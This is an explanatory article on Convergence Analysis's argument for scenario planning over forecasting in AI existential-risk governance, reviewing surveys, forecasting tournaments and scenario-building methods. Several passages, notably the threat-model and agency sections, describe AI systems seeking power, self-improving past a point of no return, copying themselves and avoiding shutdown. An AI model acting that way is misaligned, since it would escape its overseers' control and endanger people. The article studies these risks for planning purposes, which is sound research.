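# Convergence Analysis's case for scenario planning on existential risk from AI

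## Why Convergence Analysis argued against relying on forecasts

Convergence Analysis is a non-profit think tank that works on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment or dystopia. It grew out of a research collaboration that David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain began in 2017. They worked on existential risk strategy until 2021, and a larger team formed over the next two years. In March 2024 the group relaunched with ten people and a research programme on scenarios.

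In February 2024 Convergence Analysis published the programme's first article, *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, in which Corin Katzke argued that people working on AI governance (the rules and institutions that steer the development and use of AI) should not rely on forecasts alone. A forecast is a stated probability or date for a future event, which anyone can later score against what happened. Scenario planning is a family of methods for evaluating strategies across several plausible futures instead of one predicted future. Herman Kahn developed scenarios at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s to think through hypothetical nuclear wars. Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Shell, where managers used scenarios in the early 1970s to consider a sharp rise in the oil price before the shock of 1973.

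Katzke most wants to plan for the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that causes significant, irreversible changes across all of society, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Futures in which TAI arrives soon are called short timelines. The time left until TAI is a strategic parameter, an uncertain feature of the world that affects which strategy is best. Another is alignment difficulty, or how hard it is to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. A scenario sets several such parameters to particular values, often with a narrative. To judge a strategy within a scenario, Katzke uses threat models, which describe an existential catastrophe and the path that leads to it, and theories of victory, which describe a state in which humanity has averted existential catastrophe and a strategy for reaching that state.

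### The argument in three steps

Katzke starts with expert forecasts. In the autumn of 2023, a team led by the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When a different group of respondents was asked about occupations instead of tasks, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart.

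A second change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away with the first method and 17 years away with the second. Grace and colleagues conclude, in a line Katzke quotes, that even the combined answer to a given question is "not an accurate guide to the answer".

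Wording may not explain the whole gap between the answers about tasks and occupations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and respondents may have pictured more physical work when they thought about occupations. Grace and colleagues also reach a milder conclusion than Katzke does. They note that averages of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, and they want researchers' forecasts to be used alongside hardware trends and economic analysis. The survey's instability is a stronger objection to using it for planning. The 50% date for the question about tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, so any plan built around the 2022 figure of 2060 would have had to be redone.

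Katzke next considers people who specialize in forecasting. They usually start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. For many questions about existential risk from AI, there are no similar cases. Humanity has never gone through a transition to TAI, so nobody can count how often such transitions end well.

Forecasters' track record on easier AI questions is mixed. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) commissioned questions on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of thousands of users. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that the site's combined forecast "narrowly beats chance". Its average logarithmic score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all such numerical questions on Metaculus. Spreading probability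 evenly over the whole range of answers would score zero. Prize money had not improved the forecasts, and forecasts made about two years ahead did no worse than those made less than a year ahead.

Katzke reports that Metaculus staff had already disputed an earlier charge that the site's AI forecasts were near chance. Their reply used the Brier score, the usual measure for yes-or-no questions. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all questions, where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33. On 64 yes-or-no AI questions from across the site (a different set from the 2019 tournament), the median of users' forecasts scored 0.207. A more elaborate aggregate, which gives more weight to users with good records, scored 0.182.

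A perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) on a question, which is 0.207 when *p* is about 71% or 29%. The Metaculus crowd therefore did about as well as an ideal forecaster would on questions where the best anyone could say was "probably" or "probably not". Its score could reflect poor forecasting or hard questions, and Metaculus suspects that AI questions are intrinsically harder. The distinction hardly matters for Katzke's purpose, because a planner gets little information either way. The crowd had a clearer lead on numerical questions, with an error score of 0.096 against 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly.

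AI experts may lack forecasting skill and forecasters may lack AI knowledge, but few people changed their minds when the Forecasting Research Institute brought experts and forecasters together. The institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists in fields such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short horizons. They wrote down probabilities, argued in teams for months, and could earn money by persuading others. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert ended up putting the chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts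 on AI risk and timelines* reports that domain experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues later suggested in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the deadlock would be less puzzling if participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed rather than weighing evidence impartially, and did so more freely the longer it would be before their forecasts could be checked. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run and ordinary ones for the short run. The organisers had not expected existing methods to be enough. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, March 2022) proposed a new generation of forecasting tournaments because existing ones were poorly suited to existential risk.

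Katzke concludes from these three failures that AI governance lacks the strategic clarity to choose among its medium-term options, and that it should take up scenario planning. Katzke presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. One of its uses is to identify which questions are worth forecasting.

### Was the tournament a fair test?

In the discussion under the post, readers objected that the tournament was weak evidence of how good forecasting can be. One superforecaster who took part had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organisers seemed to have picked experts for having some respectable publication on a catastrophic risk, and many superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was hype. On this view, the people best able to predict AI mostly work at the leading laboratories, where much of what they know is a trade secret, and they did not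 take part. Other participants complained about slow comment threads and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

In a smaller study in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who thought AI was an existential danger and eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They debated in writing and on video calls. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, according to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and from 25% to 20% among the worried participants. Half of the worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed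 the change to the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

So lack of effort and mutual misunderstanding probably do not explain the deadlock. The complaint about missing insiders still applies, because the institute found its worried experts through Open Philanthropy staff and the effective altruism community, and nine of the eleven sceptics were generalists. It also chose people because they disagreed strongly, so their continued disagreement is less surprising.

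### How the forecasts fared

Katzke wrote before most of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the forecasts on them. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

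| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. A person's accuracy on the short-range questions had no relation to their view of long-range risk. This last result is the most damaging to the case for relying on forecasts, because people hoped such tournaments would show whose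 long-term forecasts to trust, based on their short-term record.

All this supports Katzke's first premise, but the AI forecasts tended to err in one direction, and a planner can correct for a consistent bias more easily than for random error. Prieto had found the same bias in the 2019 questions, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and publications.

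Forecasters who follow AI closely have also done better over short spans. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined one-year predictions by 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI and half of them expecting machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecast for a cybersecurity benchmark was far too low (62% against 82%). They were weaker on questions other than benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, about half the actual $30.4 billion, and they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk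 to "high", which it did. These results give the objectors some support, because they show that people who know the field can predict test scores a year out, but governance depends more on the other kind of question, such as revenue and risk ratings.

Long-range AI forecasts are still changing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of a standing panel. Panelists had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 since the previous summer, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts. They also predicted the longest software task the best model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median predictions were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes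 before the survey closed.

The same panel's forecast gives planners more than a single date. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work at a comparable cost, and the median expert expected it in 2050. That date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a one-in-five chance within about thirteen years. A government that prepared only for 2050 would be misusing the forecast. Much of Katzke's warning against "banking on a single predicted future" is about this mistake, which forecasters already avoid when they report a full spread of probabilities.

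### Whether scenarios do any better

Katzke argues for scenario planning from the failings of forecasts, but gives no track record for scenario planning itself. Even if every forecast of AI were worthless, that would not show that scenario planning works. Scenario planners face the same conditions that defeat forecasters, with no precedents and no feedback for decades. They also have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and those judgments are rough, unwritten probabilities.

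Planners rely on probabilities more openly when they choose a strategy. Katzke writes that the ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but most will work in some and fail in others, and then planners must decide which scenarios are more likely. Suppose a government can pursue only one of two policies. Emergency controls on AI companies would cut existential risk by six percentage points if TAI arrives within ten years, and by one point if it comes later. Patient treaty-building would cut it by two points in the first case and four in the second. The emergency controls are the better choice if the chance of TAI within ten years is above three in seven, about 43%, and treaty-building is better if the chance is lower.

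The planner in this example still needs a forecast, but it can be much less precise. If every credible estimate falls on the same side of 43%, the choice is the same even if the experts disagree. If the estimates fall on both sides, the planner knows which question needs more work. This is the best reading of Katzke's claim that scenario planning finds the right questions to forecast, and it holds up whatever one thinks of the tournaments. Some of the sceptics in the 2023 study reasoned similarly. One thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance.

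A reader of the post made a stronger case for scenarios, arguing that experts who disagree about dates may still agree about what would happen under given conditions, so conditional statements could be sounder than outright predictions. Katzke replied that it would take data to show that conditional forecasts converge. The data so far are discouraging. Both sides of the adversarial collaboration thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance across nearly the whole economy by 2100, but they disagreed about whether such systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. The tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction risk when told to assume that general or transformative AI arrives by 2070, but this doesn't show that they would then agree with the experts.

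There is also direct evidence that scenario exercises can make judgment worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped to run the persuasion tournament, had specialists work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%, which is logically impossible. Each scenario made its outcome easier to picture, so the specialists raised its probability without lowering the others to compensate. The effect was stronger among the "foxes", the eclectic thinkers who were otherwise Tetlock's better forecasters. Grace and colleagues cite the same book as evidence that subject experts predict poorly, so it counts against both of the methods that Katzke compares. However, Tetlock measured probabilities, while advocates of scenarios mostly promise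 better decisions. Much of the criticism doesn't apply to planners who use scenarios to find out where a strategy fails and estimate probabilities separately.

Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed such a division of labour in 2020, in *A Better Crystal Ball*. Scoblic later co-wrote the Metaculus analysis. Planners first write a set of contrasting scenarios and then, for each one, a cluster of short-range questions whose answers would be early signs that the world was heading that way. Forecasters put probabilities on the questions, and as the answers come in, planners adjust how much weight they give each scenario. Planners can thus check their scenarios against events, while forecasters work on questions that bear on a decision.

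Forecasting now takes less human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by mid-2026 AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on a running test of forecasting skill, which includes prediction-market questions that call for judgment about one-off events. Finding early signs that tell the scenarios apart is harder. Participants in the 2023 study spent much of their eight weeks searching for questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their views on catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A typical pair of opponents were about 23 percentage points apart, and learning the answer was expected to narrow that gap by little more than one point.

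## How to build scenarios and use them to test a strategy

All the methods in Convergence Analysis's February 2024 post begin with a list of strategic parameters. Katzke took the term from Matthijs Maas, who argues in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* that people with different views of these parameters end up with different theories of what to do. Common examples are timelines, alignment difficulty, and takeoff, which is how fast AI's capabilities grow as it approaches and passes human level.

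A parameter can be continuous, like the number of years until TAI, or discrete, like the technical design that TAI will use. Some parameters are fixed facts, such as whether generally intelligent systems tend to pursue goals. Others depend on policy, such as whether international safety standards exist. Some actors can also change parameters that others can't. A start-up has to take export controls on computer chips as given, but the US government can rewrite them. Katzke thinks there is no single correct list, because the right parameters depend on the question.

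### One parameter, then two

The simplest set of scenarios varies one parameter. The economist Anton Korinek considered three timelines to artificial general intelligence (AGI): business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five. *Core Views on AI Safety*, by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, varies the difficulty of making AI safe. It distinguishes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios and considers the company's research plan in each.

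Anthropic plans to develop better techniques for making AI systems safe and better ways of measuring how safe they are. If safety is easy, the techniques will help developers build beneficial systems and the measurements will confirm that the systems are safe. If the difficulty is intermediate, the techniques may avert a catastrophe, and the measurements will be essential for keeping risk low. If safety is close to impossible, the failure of the techniques will be an important sign of that, and the measurements will help Anthropic convince others.

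Katzke hopes to find a plan that is of some use in every scenario. In the pessimistic case, however, Anthropic's plan works only if other people accept the evidence in time to stop, and that depends on timelines as well as difficulty.

Planners often take two parameters and combine the extremes of each, which gives four scenarios in a 2×2 grid. Katzke combines all three of Korinek's timelines with Anthropic's three levels of difficulty, and numbers the resulting scenarios from 1 to 9:

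| Making AI safe is... | Business as usual | AGI in about 20 years | AGI in about 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy (optimistic)** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Hard but possible (intermediate)** | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Close to impossible (pessimistic)** | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The grid is an illustration and the only set of scenarios in the post. Katzke does not give its nine cells narratives or probabilities, or test any strategy on them.

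Katzke uses the grid to explain combination effects, in which the better value of one parameter depends on the value of another. If alignment is easy, TAI may do more good than harm, and then it might be better to have it sooner. Scenario 3, with AGI in five years, might therefore be better than scenario 2, with AGI in 20, even though the longer timeline may seem preferable when considered separately. A policy that delayed AGI by 15 years would add valuable research time if alignment is hard (the bottom row), by turning scenario 9 into scenario 8, but it might only postpone the benefits if alignment is easy (the top row).

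Katzke calls the example hypothetical, and a reader can reject it. Early AGI might be dangerous even if alignment is easy, because people could misuse it before governments adapt. The logical point still holds, because a planner who scores timelines and alignment separately has to give delay the same score in every row.

### When there are too many combinations

The number of scenarios is the number of values for each parameter multiplied together, so it grows quickly as parameters are added. Katzke says that reasoning through every scenario is usually feasible with at most four to six parameters. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield reached that limit when they asked whether European Union competition law would remain enforceable as AI advances. Four of their parameters have three values each: the input that matters most to AI progress, the speed of development, the capability of the systems,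 and the number of leading developers. The fifth has six values, and covers both whether the developers are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate. Together they give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield instead assessed the law against each parameter separately, so they had only 18 values to consider.

*Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) also uses this approach, with six variables. It predicts that, all else being equal, enforcement will be weaker when AI is more capable, because a company could use the AI to conceal a cartel or the extent of its market power. It predicts stronger enforcement against a monopolist than against one of many rivals, because a monopolist's market power is easier to prove. Enforcement would also be stronger if computing power were the bottleneck,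 because regulators can measure it and order a company to sell some.

Katzke objects that this approach misses combination effects, and the 2022 essay probably contains one. Monopoly makes the regulator's case easier to prove, but a monopolist with very capable AI might hide its market power or capture the regulator. Monopoly could therefore help enforcement when AI is less capable but hurt it when AI is very capable. Hua and Belfield mention that concentrated wealth and power could weaken enforcement, but because they hold everything else equal, they cannot say when it would. Katzke accepts that a few scenarios may be enough for a single policy area like this one.

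### How morphological analysis discards combinations

General Morphological Analysis reduces a large set of combinations to those that are internally consistent. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) give a small worked example in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*. They wanted scenarios for human civilization a thousand years from now, as a guide to what astronomers might look for on other planets.

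They first chose parameters and listed the possible values of each. The economy could have scarcity or not. Political power could belong to one ruler, a few, everyone or no one. Society could be hierarchical or distributed. Taking one value from each list gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations.

Next the researchers checked whether each of the 20 possible pairs of values could hold in the same world. Claude, an AI model, drafted arguments for and against each pair, and the researchers corrected its mistakes and made the final judgments. They scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and rejected any that scored below 2, such as rule by one paired with a distributed society.

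Rejecting a pair removes every combination that contains it, so this one judgment eliminates two of the sixteen combinations, one with scarcity and one without. The researchers rejected eight pairs in all, which left only three combinations, none of them with rule by no one.

The method saves more work when there are more parameters, because each new parameter multiplies the number of combinations, while the number of pairs grows only roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Ritchey (2015) estimates in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* that a set of 100,000 combinations needs no more than a few hundred judgments about pairs. Ritchey (2022) puts the typical reduction at 90% or even 99% in *General Morphological Analysis*.

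Analysts can reject a pair for several reasons. Some pairs are logically contradictory. In a 1990s Swedish study of bomb shelters, building only in the largest cities contradicted giving everyone shelters of the same quality. Other pairs conflict with what people know about the world, as a plan to prevent earthquakes would. Analysts may also exclude pairs they consider undesirable, but Ritchey says they should do so with care and label these exclusions clearly.

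With AI, most rejections would have to rest on knowledge of the world that planners lack. An analyst who was sure that current machine learning could never produce a fast takeoff would remove every scenario containing both, and nobody would test a strategy against them. The choice of cut-off can also affect how many scenarios remain. For a second set of parameters, on technology, Haqq-Misra and colleagues kept only pairs with the top score, which reduced 360 combinations to 11.

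### Four futures from fifteen million combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) applied a variant of the method to AI in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. Their 14 parameters range from capability and takeoff to race dynamics and international governance, and yield 15,116,544 combinations. Both the paper and Katzke give the total number of values as 47, which is one too high. The paper's appendix defines 46 values, with four parameters of four values and ten of three, and the paper correctly calculates the number of combinations from these (4⁴ × 3¹⁰).

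The researchers surveyed people working on AI and its risks. They received 79 sets of ratings for how likely each value was and 42 for how much impact it would have. They then averaged the ratings of every two values and used a standard algorithm to sort the pairs into clusters of similar scores. The user of the algorithm chooses the number of clusters. Kilian and colleagues settled on four, and wrote a narrative for each:

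| Scenario | Advanced AI arrives | What happens | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | After about 2062 | Countries turn inward and AI advances slowly | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | 2042–2062 | Technology giants gain power over states | Institutions cannot keep up |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | 2042–2062 | General abilities emerge from networks of AI agents | Distributed systems with the wrong goals |
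| Emergence | Before 2042 | A fast takeoff in a non-Western state during an arms race | AI systems that seek power |

Balancing Act assumes that AI will improve only marginally on the systems of 2022. AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad rules that out.

Katzke likes that this approach reduces many parameters to a few scenarios, but objects that the relationships between parameters come from expert forecasts, so the scenarios can be no more reliable than those forecasts. One reader replied that experts might agree on conditional statements. A cluster would then be like a coherent hypothesis, which could be more reliable than the separate forecasts, and planners could assign it a probability later. Katzke answered that 14 parameters form 91 pairs, and doubted that experts would agree about enough of them. The wording of questions might also sway experts' answers about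 relationships, as it sways their forecasts.

The maximum number of linked pairs is 91. Ritchey tells analysts to first find out which parameters directly constrain each other and to leave the other pairs unlinked, because assuming a link that doesn't exist can rule out possible futures. But each linked pair requires at least nine judgments about the parameters' values, and linking all 91 pairs would require 981.

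The reader's defence is sound in principle, but it does not fit how Kilian and colleagues built their scenarios. They told respondents to rate each value independently. AGI received 0.51 for likelihood and a competitive takeoff 0.55, so the pair received the average, 0.53. These scores are better read as ratings than as probabilities, because a pair cannot be more probable than AGI alone, and the scores for the three timelines add up to 1.51 instead of 1. Averaging puts values with similar ratings together, whether or not one makes the other more likely. The researchers also calculated correlations, but these show only which ratings rise and fall together.

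The consistency check may have removed almost no pairs. The paper reports that 1,120 pairs remained after redundant and inconsistent ones were removed, but the 14 parameters can form only 981. Its appendix also lists three superintelligence scenarios, and counting them as a fifteenth parameter raises the possible total to 1,119, which would mean that nearly every pair remained. The four scenarios are a useful range of futures to test a strategy against, from mild to extreme, but they are weak evidence about which conditions go together.

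Cross-impact balance analysis would suit the reader's argument better. As *Polyscene* (2026) describes it, analysts judge how the values influence one another and keep only the combinations where those influences are consistent.

The four scenarios already specify how strong international governance is and how well companies coordinate on safety, which Kilian and colleagues class among the things policy can influence most directly. A government using the scenarios to test a treaty would have to remove these parameters first, or it would be assuming part of the result it was trying to test.

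### Drawing the relationships

In *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), Clarke and colleagues map the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic risk from AI. They keep their parameters and draw the relationships between them. Katzke counts 26 parameters, each with sub-parameters. For instance, whether advanced AI acts as an agent affects whether it will try to modify itself or design successors. That affects the chance of a very fast takeoff, which affects the chance of catastrophe.

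With the diagram method, planners can represent a strategy as a change to one parameter and follow its effects through the diagram. With the other methods, they first build scenarios and then separately work out how the strategy affects existential risk in each. Katzke criticizes the diagram method as fragile because it takes a lot of work in advance, all of which has to be right, and because a simple diagram is unlikely to capture such complex and unprecedented events. Katzke adds that safety engineers have moved away from models based on chains of cause and effect for similar reasons.

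That comparison is slightly inaccurate, because the arrows in the diagram do not always stand for causes. An arrow from A to B means that learning about A should change one's estimate of B. A falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, but moving the needle does not change the weather. This makes strategies harder to test, because before treating a strategy as a change to one parameter, planners have to check that the arrows leading from that parameter are causal. The diagram also has no loops, so it cannot directly show a race causing an accident that leads to regulation, which then slows the race.

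Later work addresses some of the practical problems. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a quantitative version that represents the extreme disagreement among experts separately from uncertainty about the outcome. A thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, aims to reduce the labour of building such models by extracting them from texts automatically. A model built this way can still reproduce a mistaken structure from the arguments in the texts.

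### Threat models as the test

Katzke sorts the threat models that planners would use to judge a strategy into four types. Earlier work by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues and by Kilian and colleagues used the same types under slightly different names. Intentional threats come from people who misuse AI. Structural threats come from the way AI and its surroundings affect each other, as when automation around nuclear weapons erodes each side's trust in deterrence. Accidental threats are unintended failures of a system or mistakes by its developers. Agential threats come from AI systems that pursue harmful goals of their own, for example by acquiring power.

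Which strategy looks best can depend on the choice of threat models. Alignment research would be most valuable in the Emergence scenario, where the danger is a power-seeking system. It would be much less useful in Accelerating Change, where institutions cannot keep up with technology and corporate power. A planner who considered only agential threats would overrate alignment research in Accelerating Change.

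Katzke observes that most discussions of existential risk from AI leave out some types of risk. One example is the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. An Anthropic employee objected that people at the company had been thinking about all four types. Katzke replied that the point was only about the risks the policy explicitly listed, which were misuse and "autonomy and replication".

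The types also overlap. A race between companies could lead one of them to cut spending on security, and someone could then steal its system and misuse it. A strategy aimed only at misuse would address the last step but not the race.

Katzke raises three difficulties with using threat models. One is that it is unclear which threats are both plausible and existential. A massive cyberattack or a sudden AI-driven market crash, for example, would do great harm without directly threatening humanity's future.

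Planners cannot ignore these smaller disasters, however, because they can indirectly raise or lower existential risk. Misinformation could leave society less able to deal with other threats, while an accident could serve as a warning and improve the response. These indirect effects make some strategies very hard to score. For example, a rule that prevents small accidents reduces harm now but might also prevent the shock that would have led to stronger rules.

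Finally, the strategy that most reduces existential risk from AI may not produce the best outcome overall. It may not minimize total existential risk, because AI might help humanity survive other dangers. If AI systems come to have interests that matter morally, their welfare counts too. These other effects matter when comparing scenarios 2 and 3, because the case for having AGI sooner depends on the good it would do, and a test that counts only AI catastrophes leaves that out.

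## The scenarios Convergence built, March 2024 to February 2025

In the spring of 2024 the team published a plan for using its methods, *AI Clarity* (Bullock, Katzke and colleagues, 2024). The plan divided the programme into exploring scenarios and evaluating strategies. To explore scenarios, the researchers would look for paths to existential catastrophe, collect scenarios that others had proposed, choose the parameters that distinguish them, and generate new combinations. To evaluate strategies, they would collect proposals for AI safety and governance, judge how each performed in different scenarios, and recommend those that best reduced existential risk across all plausible scenarios.

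The agenda prioritized short timelines because they would leave society little time to prepare. Convergence Analysis also saw a risk that its detailed scenarios would show developers a faster route to advanced AI or attract investors to it, so the team planned to publish general insights and hold back technical details where necessary.

### TAI as the milestone

In March 2024, Convergence Analysis published *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk*, in which Justin Bullock and Elliot McKernon explained why the team built its scenarios around transformative AI (TAI) instead of AGI or superintelligence. The term describes an effect on society, whatever kind of system causes it. A totalitarian state might use AI to defeat its rivals and make its rule permanent, or someone might use AI to develop a virus that kills nearly everyone. Neither case requires AI that matches people at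 everything, so a planner who watched only for AGI could miss both. Bullock and McKernon suggested the automation of a large fraction of current tasks as a practical sign that TAI could transform society.

They also considered TAI well defined, but Convergence has used the term in two ways. Bullock and McKernon define it as AI that *causes* irreversible changes across society. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who wrote the team's work on timelines, defines it as AI *capable* of causing them, and dates its arrival to its first appearance in a laboratory. Under the first definition, a government that waits for confirmation that TAI has arrived will act too late, because society will already have changed. Using the second requires someone to judge how a system would affect society if people used it widely.

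Bullock and McKernon recognise that there may be a delay between development and transformation, but think it could be short. People adopt new technology faster than they used to, and an AI agent acting on its own goals might not need anyone to adopt it.

### When people expected TAI

Qureshi's *Timelines to Transformative AI*, also from March 2024, compared predictions from surveys, forecasting platforms, individual experts and quantitative models. Most of the recent median predictions put TAI, or something close to it, 10 to 40 years away, and many people had recently moved their dates earlier. In February 2024 Metaculus users gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2031, ten years earlier than they had predicted a year before.

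Superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament expected AGI to take longer. To make the question checkable, the organisers asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe that AGI existed. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The domain experts' figures were 9%, 46% and 87%.

Qureshi was cautious about the apparent agreement among the other sources. For decades people have tended to predict that advanced AI is about 30 years away. Forecasters may also copy one another, so ten similar predictions can be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. The move towards earlier dates was also recent. Experts whom Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2040, seven years earlier than the equivalent date in the 2023 survey.

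The review concluded that nobody should rely on a single date, but that short timelines were credible enough to prepare for. If TAI came early, governments would have to act quickly and spend heavily, so Qureshi thought planning should give short timelines extra weight. That conclusion requires only a modest probability of early TAI, and most of the doubts about the forecasts don't undermine it.

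### Four scenarios about agency

The danger from TAI depends on what kind of system it is as well as when it arrives. In April 2024 Convergence Analysis published Katzke's *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-risk*, which considers two parameters. One is whether TAI will be agentic by default, meaning that it forms and carries out plans using something like beliefs and desires. The other is whether such agents will seek power by default. Katzke suggests a strategy for each of the four combinations:

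| | Agents seek power by default | Agents do not seek power by default |
|---|---|---|
| **TAI is agentic by default** | Avoid building TAI, because catastrophe is the default outcome | Treat AI systems as collaborators, concentrate on other threats, and consider whether the systems matter morally |
| **TAI is not agentic by default** | Avoid building agents, and quickly develop defences in case someone does | Treat AI systems as tools, and concentrate on threats such as misuse |

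The usual reason to expect power-seeking is instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources are useful for almost any goal. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow offers counterexamples. For example, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by hoarding resources. For goals chosen at random, Gallow finds only a bias towards certain choices, including those that leave more options open later.

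Katzke answers that the goals of AI systems will not be random. Developers will probably want AI to pursue the sorts of goals people have, and will train it on data that people produced. Power helps with many of those goals. But a very capable system could fail to seek power even when power would help. It might act on competing habits and impulses, and perform very well at familiar tasks without looking for advantages elsewhere.

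TAI might also not consist of agents in the dangerous sense. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the researcher Eric Drexler argues that developers could get the benefits of superintelligence from a collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translation. Katzke accepts that this is possible but doubts that it settles what developers will do. A single agent might be easier to build for some valuable tasks, and a company that expected a large reward for finishing first might accept the extra risk.

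Agents might also make themselves more dangerous. An agent that can examine its own reasoning might notice that better reasoning would serve its goals. It might then improve its reasoning, which would make it better at making further improvements. If so, developers could pass the point of no return before they had built anything that seeks power.

Katzke calls the four scenarios speculative and treats agency as a matter of degree, which a table with two rows can't show. A larger weakness is that each strategy is matched to the scenario it suits. Convergence had promised in its agenda to judge strategies across scenarios, and a planner who doesn't know which of the four is true needs that comparison. Avoiding TAI would give up great benefits if AI systems are tools, while treating them as tools could end in catastrophe if they seek power. Choosing between these strategies requires some view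 of how likely each scenario is.

### Three trajectories at Threshold 2030

On 30 and 31 October 2024, Convergence and Metaculus held a conference in Boston on what AI might do to the economy by 2030. The *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* gives the number of experts as 25, while the conference report, published a month earlier, gives it as 30. The experts included economists, AI policy specialists and forecasters from organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the OECD and the United Nations.

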